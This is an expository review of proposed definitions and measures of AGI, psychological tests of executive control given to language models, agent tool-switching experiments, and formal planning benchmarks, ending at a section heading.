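*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. A system can earn up to ten points in each of ten areas, such as general knowledge, mathematics and speed, and 100 points would mean AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since released newer models.

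Hendrycks and colleagues divide executive function among several areas. Working memory is a separate area worth ten points. Planning and adaptation are worth one point each. They illustrate adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to infer an unstated sorting rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation. Inhibition and keeping to a goal have no points of their own, although one of the memory tasks comes close to testing the latter, because the system has to keep applying a user's rules without reminders.

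Hendrycks and colleagues' sample planning problem is a fourteen-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities. The stays add up to sixteen days, but each of the two flight days counts for both cities. London has to come in the middle and Bucharest last, so the traveller is in Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, in London on days 7 to 10 and in Bucharest on days 10 to 14. A program can find this itinerary by trying all six orders of the three cities, so solving the problem is weak evidence that a system could plan a job with hundreds of steps. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that solving their examples doesn't prove mastery of an ability.

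The weights are a bigger problem. A system that could plan anything would score only one point more than an otherwise identical system that couldn't plan at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that the total can hide a crippling weakness, so they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets strength in one area make up for the absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would prevent this. But it would give GPT-5 a total of zero because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and that isn't very informative either.

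*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted. Most of the sample items are questions from an examiner, who has already decided what the system should do next.

### Levels and profiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the Levels of AGI scale, which separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. By their approximate ratings, AlphaZero was superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "Emerging", meaning comparable to an unskilled person or slightly better. They don't list executive functions, but they do require a general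 system to be able to learn new tasks and to ask a person for help when needed. They left the choice of test tasks to later work.

DeepMind's 2026 framework describes in more detail how to compare a system with people. Burnell and colleagues want the test tasks kept private, so that no system can have trained on the answers, and they want independent auditors to check the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because the format itself can raise or lower a score. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The system's result in each faculty is the percentage of these adults it outperforms, and the percentages for the ten faculties form a profile.

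A system might outperform 95% of adults at reasoning but only 20% at executive functions. A single score for executive functions could still obscure a large difference between, for example, good planning and poor inhibition. Even among the students in Miyake's study, the correlations between separate functions were only moderate. Planning is also part of a second faculty, problem solving, which includes breaking a problem into subgoals.

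The framework is still largely a plan. When Burnell and colleagues announced it, they counted executive functions among the five faculties with the largest gaps in available tests and opened a public contest to fill those gaps.

| Proposal | Result | Standard of comparison | Place of executive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | People, on tasks that need only innate knowledge | None of its own |
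| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten scores and a total out of 100 | A well-educated adult | Ten points for working memory, one each for planning and adaptation |
| Morris and colleagues | A level of performance, narrow or general | Adults who have the skill in question | Not listed, though learning new tasks and asking for help are required |
| Burnell and colleagues | A profile of ten percentages | A representative sample of adults | One faculty of ten, with planning also part of problem solving |

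### Whether AGI is a milestone

Some critics argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no particular level of ability has special significance and nothing observable happens when a system reaches one. They contrast it with the first nuclear test, where observers could see that the bomb worked. They expect the economic effects of AI to come over decades, as firms reorganise their work around the technology. They conclude that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act.

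Events in September 2026 lend this some support. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. The journalist George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked several researchers about the claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that the first large language models, released years before Astra, were already general. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness said that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet or use so much computing power for even the simplest query. Much of their disagreement is about what "AGI" means, and examining Astra more closely wouldn't resolve that.

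Researchers who measure profiles can accept most of this objection, because they don't need to define an endpoint. Morris and colleagues recommend studying the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. If one system outperforms 20% of adults at executive functions and its successor outperforms 60%, the change is observable even if 50% has no special significance. This doesn't answer the economic part of the objection, because researchers have yet to show how well such profiles predict performance in real work.

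Work can be a conceptual advance without reaching a milestone. In the 1970s, interleaving steps toward different goals was an advance in planning, though nobody would have called the resulting planners AGI and they had no visible effect on the economy.

### The same behaviour from different causes

A profile alone cannot identify a conceptual advance, because it records a system's behaviour and not how the system produces it. Two systems can have identical profiles even if one improved because its model is larger and the other because it has a new, general way of detecting that a plan has failed.

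Morris and colleagues, like Burnell and colleagues, deliberately set mechanism aside, and they have good reasons. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, for example, so a definition of AGI that required it would be impractical. A definition that required human-like learning would exclude language models whatever they could do. But Morris and colleagues add in a footnote that research into the inner workings of models may eventually make it possible to measure processes too.

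Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to the question of causes when they describe "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another. For instance, a developer may have a model reread an entire collection of documents at every step because it has no lasting memory of them. They recommend narrowly targeted tasks that are harder to pass this way. Chollet goes further by counting a system's built-in knowledge and practice against its score. But even a very high score on his measure would show only that the system learned efficiently, not what made it efficient.

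### Four working tests

The four tests below combine arguments from these works and from the theory of search. None of the works proposes them as a set.

1. Equal compute: with the same compute, the new method solves more problems, or its cost grows more slowly as the problems get longer.
2. Removal: the gain disappears when researchers take out the part that they credit with it.
3. Transfer: the gain carries over to tasks with new rules and new goals.
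4. Own control: the system sets its subgoals, checks its progress and changes course by itself, instead of receiving this control from people or from a harness written for the task.

The equal-compute and removal tests help establish that an idea caused the gain. Passing the tests of transfer and own control is evidence that the gain made the system more general. A new chess program that passed only the equal-compute and removal tests would still be an advance in chess.

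#### Equal compute

A comparison at a single problem length can mislead. Suppose an established method has to test $3^d$ sequences to find a plan of $d$ steps, and a new one has to test $1000 \times 2^d$. At twelve steps the new method looks worse, because it tests 4.1 million sequences and the old one tests 531,441. The two are about even at seventeen steps, and at thirty the new method tests about 190 times fewer. A thousandfold increase in compute adds about six steps to the longest plan the old method can find and about ten for the new one. Halving the number of calculations per sequence lets the old method solve a few more problems, but the total number of calculations still triples with every added step.

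However, "equal" is hard to define. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times as much training compute made up for a fifteenfold cut in search compute. An evaluator who equalised only the search would credit the better-trained player with a better method, although both players used the same one. Adding the two kinds of compute doesn't solve this problem, because developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over any number of uses. Bach's complaint about systems that read the entire internet suggests that evaluators need to take the same care with data.

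Some ideas also work only with a great deal of compute. AlphaZero began with random play, so a comparison early in its training would have favoured almost any older chess program. The fairest version of the test therefore compares methods across a range of compute levels and problem lengths, but a good idea may still fail it because nobody has yet had enough compute to make it work.

#### Removal

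Suppose a company adds a file in which its system records the goal, and the share of long tasks that the system completes rises from 40% to 60%. If the share falls back to about 40% without the file, the file probably caused the improvement. If it stays at 58%, the cause was probably something else, such as a newer model that the company introduced at the same time. A careful experiment would also replace the file with an equally long one of irrelevant text, because removing the file changes both the amount and the content of the text that the model processes.

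Burnell and colleagues cite secrecy and inseparable parts as their reasons for testing whole systems, and add that the human brain also consists of interconnected modules. The same reasons count against removal experiments. In software, two parts may do the same job, so removing either one changes nothing. A system may also fail without a part it has learned to rely on, even though it would have managed if trained without that part from the start.

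However, researchers can apply the removal test to the whole system rather than to the model alone. They can run the system with and without the disputed part, retraining it in between if necessary. For a leading commercial system, usually only the developer can do this, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's report.

#### Transfer

This test needs new kinds of problem, not just larger versions of familiar ones. A planner that has learned to stack blocks might face a new rule that no block may rest on a smaller one, and then a new goal, such as sorting the blocks by colour in as few moves as possible. Chollet's requirement that developers not know the tasks in advance matters here, because otherwise they could prepare the system for each change.

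It also matters whether a system's skill carries over to new problems, or only the method that produced it. With AlphaZero, only the method carried over, and Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application of it outside board games. DeepMind later adapted the method to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices. This was a much wider transfer, but DeepMind's researchers first had to recast the problem as a game.

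Chollet proposes measuring generality only over tasks that matter to people, a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. This restriction answers an objection based on the No Free Lunch theorem, which appears to rule out general methods. The theorem states that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

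People's planning can fail when the goal changes. Given a small number of points on a map, people find a nearly optimal shortest route through all of them. Chollet reports that when asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. So a system's failure on one unfamiliar goal doesn't show that it lacks general planning ability. A fair test needs many new tasks, and people should attempt the same ones.

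#### Own control

Chollet describes an engineer who solves an IQ test question and writes the solution as a program. The program will answer the question correctly, but Chollet considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Similarly, if a harness is written to make a model reproduce the billing fault, locate it, edit the code and run the tests, the plan came from the harness's developers. Evaluators can reduce this problem by finalising the harness before its developers see the tasks, using it unchanged on every task, and counting how often a person intervenes.

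Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, uses a more radical test. He argues that a system could have all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still not exercise them on its own, so he asks what it does without any prompts, schedules or outside events. Only one of the six systems he assessed stayed active by this standard, and he had built it himself. He was also the only rater and scored the other five mostly from public documentation, so his results are weak evidence. His standard also goes beyond executive function, since a system that acts only when asked may still plan very well.

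The main argument against the own-control test is again DeepMind's case for judging the whole system. If a harness comes with the product, Burnell and colleagues would count it as part of what they are testing, just as a cook who uses a recipe and a timer is still cooking. Choosing the right tool is also a form of control. But comparing the system with people, even people who have the same tools, doesn't show who did the planning. A model asked to play chess might download a chess engine and win every game. It would deserve credit for finding the engine, but the credit for the moves would belong to the engine and the people who wrote it.

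A more useful distinction is between a harness that works unchanged on any job and one that contains the plan for a particular job. This is still a matter of degree, because a general instruction to make a plan and check every step also provides a little control. Language models have also learned much of what they know about managing a task from people's writing, as people learn much of it from each other. Evaluators can measure how much job-specific help a system needs from people each time it is given a new kind of job, and whether that amount is falling.

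## Psychological tests of control given to language models

Psychologists measure control in people with short tasks that need almost no knowledge, such as sorting cards or naming colours, so an adult who makes a mistake has probably lost control of the task for a moment. Several research groups have given these tasks to language models, and their results seem to conflict. One study found that models sorted cards about as well as if they were guessing, while another found that models sorted them as well as people do. Whether the models could write out their reasoning before answering explains much of the conflict.

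### The tests and their text versions

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures cognitive flexibility. Four cards on the table show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player matches each new card to one of the four and is told only whether the choice was right. A new card with two red circles belongs with the triangle if the rule is colour, the stars if it is number, and the blue circles if it is shape. After a run of correct answers, the examiner changes the rule without saying so, and the player can discover this only by getting a card wrong. A player who keeps sorting by colour after being told this is wrong makes a perseverative error, the classic sign of inflexibility.

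In the text version, a program describes the cards in words. It usually sends the model every earlier card, choice and verdict, so the model, unlike a person, doesn't have to remember them. But the model still has to infer the rule, which the text doesn't state.

The flanker and Stroop tests measure inhibitory control. In a flanker test, the player responds to the middle item of a row and ignores its neighbours. For example, the player may have to answer "yes" if the middle letter is C and "no" if it is B, and see the row C C C B C C C. This row is incongruent because the neighbours suggest the wrong answer, whereas in a congruent row they suggest the right one. As Luo (2025) explains, the difference in performance between the two kinds of row shows how well someone suppresses interference. The Stroop test compares how well someone names the ink colour of a colour word when the ink matches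 the word and when it clashes. Plain text has no ink, so researchers can add a label instead. The model reads the word RED with the colour label "blue", and has to answer "blue".

Digit span is a memory test in which a person repeats a list of digits, either in the same order or backwards. People typically manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The backward version comes closer to testing working memory because it requires some manipulation of the digits as well as storage, while the forward version requires only storage.

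### Why two studies of card sorting disagree

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave all these tests except the Stroop to six open models, which anyone can download and run. The models date from 2024 and have between 7 and 72 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Since small changes in wording can alter a model's score, the researchers prepared thirty versions of the instructions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

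The language models had excellent memory but did much worse than people on tests of control. They repeated fifty digits almost without error. Reversing fifteen digits was harder, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 83% depending on the model, but few people could do it at all. The models sorted 27–44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70–80% for people. Picking one of the three rules at random each time would give 33%. On incongruent flanker items, the models scored 40–60% and people 93–96%, while guessing would give 50%.

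In people, working memory tends to correlate with the other executive functions, but de Langis and colleagues found no such relationship in the models. They also told the models to keep the same card-sorting rule after a correct answer, choose a different one after an incorrect answer, and attend mainly to the latest feedback. Even with these instructions, all the models did far worse at sorting than people.

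Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three commercial models from 2024. They gave each model 64 cards, changed the rule after ten correct answers in a row, and compared the results with those of 30 healthy adults. The score is the number of ten-answer runs completed, scaled to a maximum of 1. The adults averaged 0.95.

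When the models had to answer directly, none scored above 0.10, even with the cards described in words. When instructed to reason step by step first, they scored between 0.92 and 1.00. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well with pictures of the cards, but the other two models scored only between 0.5 and 0.6.

Both studies found that models sort cards badly when they answer directly. This makes sense because a direct answer leaves the model nowhere to record that colour has just failed and number is worth trying next. With written reasoning, the model can write this down and read it back when it chooses a pile.

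Written reasoning isn't always enough. De Langis and colleagues also tested two small reasoning models, each with 8 billion parameters, which did better than ordinary models on the flanker test, where each item stands alone, but not on card sorting, where the model has to use feedback from earlier in a long conversation. The models in Hao's study were leading commercial products, and their general ability may have mattered as much as the chance to reason.

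Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, measured the effect of written steps more directly on a simple memory task. For example, Leo has 15 points, James has 18 and Carol has 15. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then another 3. The model must work out how many points Leo has at the end (12). Eighteen models were given such problems, with three to seven changes in each. They solved 31.7% when they could reply only with a number, and 88.0% of the same problems when they had room to write and were told to work step by step. Most of the gain came from the changed instructions rather than the extra room.

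Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 out of 60 to 60 out of 60. On longer problems under the strict rule, all its replies ran past the length limit and counted as wrong. Its strict score therefore largely measured whether it could keep its answers short, rather than whether it could track transfers of a few points.

### Newer models and larger batteries

The card-sorting results above come mostly from 2024 models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten later models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nearly all of the ten could reason before answering. The test battery, NeuroCognition, consists of card sorting, a spatial memory game and abstract pattern puzzles.

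The models did best on card sorting. When the cards were described in words, the top models matched or exceeded the human range. They mostly did as well on a harder version that added background colour as a fourth possible rule. The weaker models made many errors on pictures of the cards, mostly after they had already found the rule. They either stopped following a rule that was working or returned to one that had already failed. Automatic notes restating the current guess and the latest feedback seemed to help, though the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

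In the spatial game, the player opens boxes to look for a hidden token. When the player finds it, the token moves to a box that has not held it before, so a good player never reopens a box that can't contain it. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. All the models had such a record, yet several scored near zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the same pictures came with a written description.

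Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the state of the game, while models have trouble manipulating information they already have. GPT-5's jump suggests that this model, at least, had the simpler problem of misreading the pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues separated basic mistakes, such as naming a box that doesn't exist, from pointless moves, and the best models made mainly pointless moves. But a model that misreads which boxes are open will also make pointless moves. The comparison with people is rough because only 11 of them took the spatial and card-sorting tests.

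*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers more tests and many more models, but not the leading commercial ones. It tests 54 open models, from tiny ones to one with 141 billion parameters, on 13 tasks. All but three of the models answered directly. The table gives average accuracy on the Stroop and digit-span tests, and errors on a go/no-go task, in which the player presses a button for one colour but not for another.

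| Measure | People | 54 models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, word and colour match | 97.6% correct | 92.6% correct |
| Stroop, word and colour clash | 92.5% correct | 55.5% correct |
| Nine digits forwards | 32.7% correct | 75.0% correct |
| Three digits backwards | 96.1% correct | 61.1% correct |
| Go/no-go, pressing when one should hold back | 21.4% of trials | 25.4% of trials |

When word and colour clashed, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The models' figure is an average that includes many very small models, so it may exaggerate how much larger ones struggle to hold back a habit. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, a clash increased errors by only about four percentage points more than it did in people, and that difference could be due to chance.

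The flanker average is misleading in a different way, because it hides the effect that the test is designed to detect. Incongruent items raised the models' error rate by 12.5 points and people's by 5.9, a difference that could also be due to chance. However, 36 of the 54 models didn't reliably beat guessing even on congruent items, so the distracting neighbours could hardly make them worse. Among the other 18, interference was far stronger than in people.

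The problem may return in larger models when tasks are longer. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, gave leading models whole lists of colour words and found that they failed as the lists grew. Neuroscience News reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of forty words, and that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did very badly on long lists. People stay accurate on such lists, though clashing words slow them down.

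Patel and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism in these models lacks executive control. Song and colleagues report two related explanations from the literature: the mechanism spreads its focus too thinly when a task becomes complex, and training a model to predict the next word rewards it for completing familiar patterns. Both could contribute, but neither can set a fixed limit on performance on single Stroop items, because large models do much better on them than small models built and trained in broadly the same way. In a list of forty words, the model must also keep track of its position, so a wrong answer may be the right colour for a neighbouring word.

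### Do the tests measure the same thing in a model?

A published test may be in a model's training data. Hou and colleagues didn't check CogBattery for this. Memorised answers would help little in card sorting, because the order of cards and rules can be different every time. But training on descriptions of the Wisconsin test would teach a model that the rule will change, which examiners don't tell people.

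To test whether the models relied on familiar wording, Hao and colleagues disguised the test. In their version, the player classifies the planetary systems of an alien civilisation by the shape of the orbit, the gases in the atmosphere or the number of moons. The results hardly changed. The models still failed when they answered directly and did well when they reasoned first. This makes it unlikely that they relied on the familiar wording, but they may still have recognised the logic of the test, which was the same.

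In CogBattery's go/no-go test, none of the nine largest models ever responded when it should have held back, whereas people did so on 21% of trials. People make this error because they have to respond quickly and their hand is already moving. The text version has no time limit and no button, so it doesn't create the habit of pressing that makes the test hard for people. A perfect score may therefore show only that the model can apply a simple rule to a colour word.

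The Stroop and flanker tests are somewhat better suited to language models, because they still contain a conflict when written as text. A language model has presumably learned to rely heavily on the words in its input, which gives it something like a habit to overcome. But "habit" here means a tendency in how the model continues a text, and researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out whether anything resembling suppression occurs.

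Psychologists treat the Stroop and flanker tasks as measures of the same thing partly because people who do well on one such task tend, modestly, to do well on others. Miyake and colleagues used the same kind of correlation to identify inhibition, shifting and updating. Hou and colleagues looked for this pattern among models. They sorted the 13 tasks into five groups by the ability each was designed to test, such as working memory or cognitive control. If these groups also apply to models, a model's scores on the other tasks in a group should help predict its score on the remaining one, beyond what its general level predicts.

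The researchers found no reliable gain in prediction. Of all the possible ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 15% did at least as well as the psychological grouping. A model's general level of performance, which rose with its size, accounted for much more than the grouping did. The researchers say this doesn't prove that models lack separate abilities, because it concerns only these 13 tasks in text form. But it is a good reason not to infer from a poor flanker score that a model has poor inhibition in general.

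The evidence that these tests predict anything else is mixed. Average scores on NeuroCognition correlated strongly with standard benchmarks (.86, with only ten models), so the battery may mainly measure how capable a model is. The harder text version of card sorting correlated only weakly with a benchmark of switching between tasks, and with ten models that weak correlation could be due to chance. But in WMIP, models that tracked the points well without written steps also tended to score well on a public test of using software tools.

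A model's score may also depend on the role it is asked to play. Hao and colleagues told their models to act like patients with various impairments of flexibility, and the models produced corresponding patterns of errors. The researchers took this as a hint that the models are organised somewhat like the brain, but it may show only that the models could imitate descriptions of such patients in their training data.

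### Agents whose tools stop working

An inflexible card player only loses points. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, moved the same problem into a setting closer to work, with agents in place of card players. An agent is a model that acts through tools, inside a harness. Here the agent receives requests to arrange meetings, and it has fifteen tools for finding a free time. They form three groups of five (A, B and C), all of which do the same job. Their names and descriptions give no clue as to which group works. The experiment runs as follows:

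1. For the first 15 turns, only the tools in group A work. The others return a bare failure message.
2. From turn 16, only group B works. Nobody tells the agent.
3. After turn 40, the session continues in three separate copies. In one, A works again. In another, C works for the first time. In the third, B simply goes on working.
4. After turn 65, each of the two copies in which something changed continues in three further copies, again with one control, up to turn 90.

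The copies share the same history, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change of tools. Without the control copy, a researcher couldn't tell whether the agent had trouble adapting or would have started making mistakes anyway.

Ye ran this 16 times with each of four models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In one run, DeepSeek settled on group A at the start and ignored both later changes. At turn 41 it tried two of A's tools and noted that all had failed. It never considered trying another group, and instead took a time from a tool for comparing time zones, drafted the email and finished with "Done."

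Overall, DeepSeek's runs fit perseveration. In 12 of the 16, it had clearly settled on group B by turn 40. When C replaced B in those runs and DeepSeek missed the change, it always went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its later failures occurred because it hadn't learned which group worked. A count of failed turns would not show this difference between the models.

#### What the score penalises

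Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, starts from the share of the agent's calls that go to the working group. This share, $s$, is computed separately for turns 16–40, 41–65 and 66–90, and the score for a full run is the product

$$\Phi = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3$$

An agent that always calls only the working group scores 1. An agent that calls one tool from the working group and one from another group at every turn gets a usable answer every time, but scores only $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. If it calls one tool from each of the three groups, its score falls to 0.04.

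GPT-5.5 behaved much like this. Its average score was 0.14, one of the lowest, though it usually called a working tool along with others. When C worked for the first time, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its tasks, compared with 66% for DeepSeek and 39% for Gemini. GPT-5.5's lowest completion rate on any path was 69%.

The control copy confirms that failure to adapt isn't the main reason for GPT-5.5's low score. It scored 0.28 when B went on working after turn 40 and 0.27 when A came back, while DeepSeek fell from 0.82 to 0.41. GPT-5.5 had more trouble with C, which had never worked before, and its score dropped to 0.14. Calling several tools takes time and money, but it is a sensible precaution when any of them might fail, and engineers build the same redundancy into ordinary software.

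#### The effect of a short instruction

Ye then added a short policy to the agents' instructions. The agents were to keep using the tool that had worked most recently, to "switch immediately to a different tool group the moment it fails", and not to mix tools from different groups in one turn. The last two columns of the table give the share of turns after C took over on which the agent called no working tool.

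| Model | Score, usual instructions | Score with the policy | No working tool, usual instructions | No working tool with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 exaggerates the improvement, because the policy forbids the extra calls that the score penalises. An agent that already called the right tool at every turn could raise its score just by dropping those calls. But GPT-5.5 also completely stopped missing the working group, which was a real gain in reliability. DeepSeek's gain is easier to interpret, since that model had often been stuck on one group. The policy hardly changed the two weaker models' scores.

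A lack of information doesn't seem to explain the original behaviour. In a few extra runs, failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, which made the change much easier to notice. GPT-5.5 then called fewer unnecessary tools, but neither its score nor DeepSeek's improved.

The description of the tools also had a large effect. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as rival providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn under the first description and about one under the second. Gemini also called fewer groups when they were described as rivals, but often chose one that didn't work. The number of tools an agent calls therefore depends partly on what its instructions imply about them, and one experiment can't establish a fixed trait of the model.

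The main patterns recurred in a different harness, though with only four runs per model. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested on a smaller scale, also tended to call extra tools when C took over, and it completed 99% of its tasks. The main comparison covers four models, so the link between general capability and response to the policy is only suggestive.

### Having an ability and using it unprompted

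GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were evidently able to follow the latest feedback and abandon a failing group, since they did so when told to, but they did it less consistently under their usual instructions. Tests with and without this explicit policy both matter. The first shows what a model can do with a suitable instruction, and the second shows what it does for a user who doesn't foresee the problem.

The policy made little difference for MiMo and Gemini, and the sorting strategy that de Langis gave to the open models of 2024 also had little effect. Those models more probably lacked the ability itself, or at least couldn't apply it over a long conversation, though a different instruction or further training might have brought it out.

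Training can move some of the control from the prompt into the model. In 2024, the models Hao tested needed an instruction to reason step by step before they could sort cards. Reasoning models now do this by default. By the standard of own control in the previous section, this is progress, because people have to supply less of the control each time.

Ye's policy works because exactly one group of tools is reliable at any time and every failure means that the group has stopped working. If good tools sometimes failed at random, switching after a single failure would often be a mistake, and it might be better to try again or to call two groups at once, as GPT-5.5 did without being told. Someone who understood the situation had to choose the policy that suited it. An agent with general flexibility would have to work out for itself which situation it was in, and this may be what remains to be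 achieved.

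## Planning problems whose answers can be checked

Formal planning problems are less ambiguous than psychological tests, because a short program can check whether a plan works, while it is hard to know what a psychological test measures in a language model. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical checker, which goes through the plan in order, confirms that each action's preconditions are met, and then confirms that the plan reaches the goal. A single illegal move makes the plan invalid, even if the rest looks sensible. The checker accepts any plan that works, so researchers don't need to know the answer in advance.

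Researchers can also generate as many new tasks as they like, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. They can make the tasks harder just by adding blocks or trucks.

Researchers usually write the tasks in PDDL, a formal language that lists facts and actions as STRIPS did, and they can replace its words without changing the problem. If "C is on A" in a blocks puzzle becomes "kfq vor tam" and every other name changes in the same way, the same moves still solve the puzzle. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, a search program descended from STRIPS, but a language model can no longer easily use what people have written about blocks.

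### The claim that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of formal tasks of this sort, in 2023. Its block puzzles have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. The language models of the time often failed them, and some solved none of the tasks with scrambled names. According to Bohnet and colleagues, Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models retrieved something roughly similar from their training data instead of working out how each action changes the state.

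In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, who had worked on PlanBench, and several colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves because they have no internal model of the world. They thought the models could still help, for example by suggesting ideas to a program that searches for plans or checks them.

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, did better than its predecessors but was still unreliable. One test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues report in *SokoBench* (2026) that an early version of o1 solved only 10–12% of the puzzles. With planning software attached, it solved about 43%, at a much higher cost.

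### Language models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) repeated the test with newer models and much harder tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, or kinds of task, from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest block puzzle has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps.

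Each language model received the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. Any valid plan counted, even if it was longer than necessary.

| System | Solved out of 360 | Solved with scrambled names |
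|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a section of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of eleven tasks could easily be due to chance. Someone who ran all three classical planners on every task would also have solved at least 253. Still, a language model that solves about as many of these tasks as a competition winner can clearly plan in the sense that PlanBench tested.

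GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out only four months apart. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump from 20 tasks to 205 probably comes from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, since GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the new kind of training from the effect of the compute OpenAI used for it.

#### Where the models win and lose

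The totals hide large differences between domains. Each row of the next table is out of 45.

| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with several robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
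| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers and transmit the data | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when the plan repeats a pattern, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Childsnack, a model that has found the steps for making one sandwich can reuse them for the next.

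Miconic is also repetitive, however, and all three classical planners solved every task in it. A lift can fetch one passenger at a time, so finding a valid plan takes no ingenuity. But with up to 470 passengers, the plan can be long, and LAMA's longest had 1,438 steps. Gemini probably failed some of these tasks because it made a slip while writing out the plan, not because it lacked a method. In Sokoban, by contrast, a bad push can leave a box stuck in a corner for good, so the player has to look ahead.

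#### Recognising a disguised puzzle

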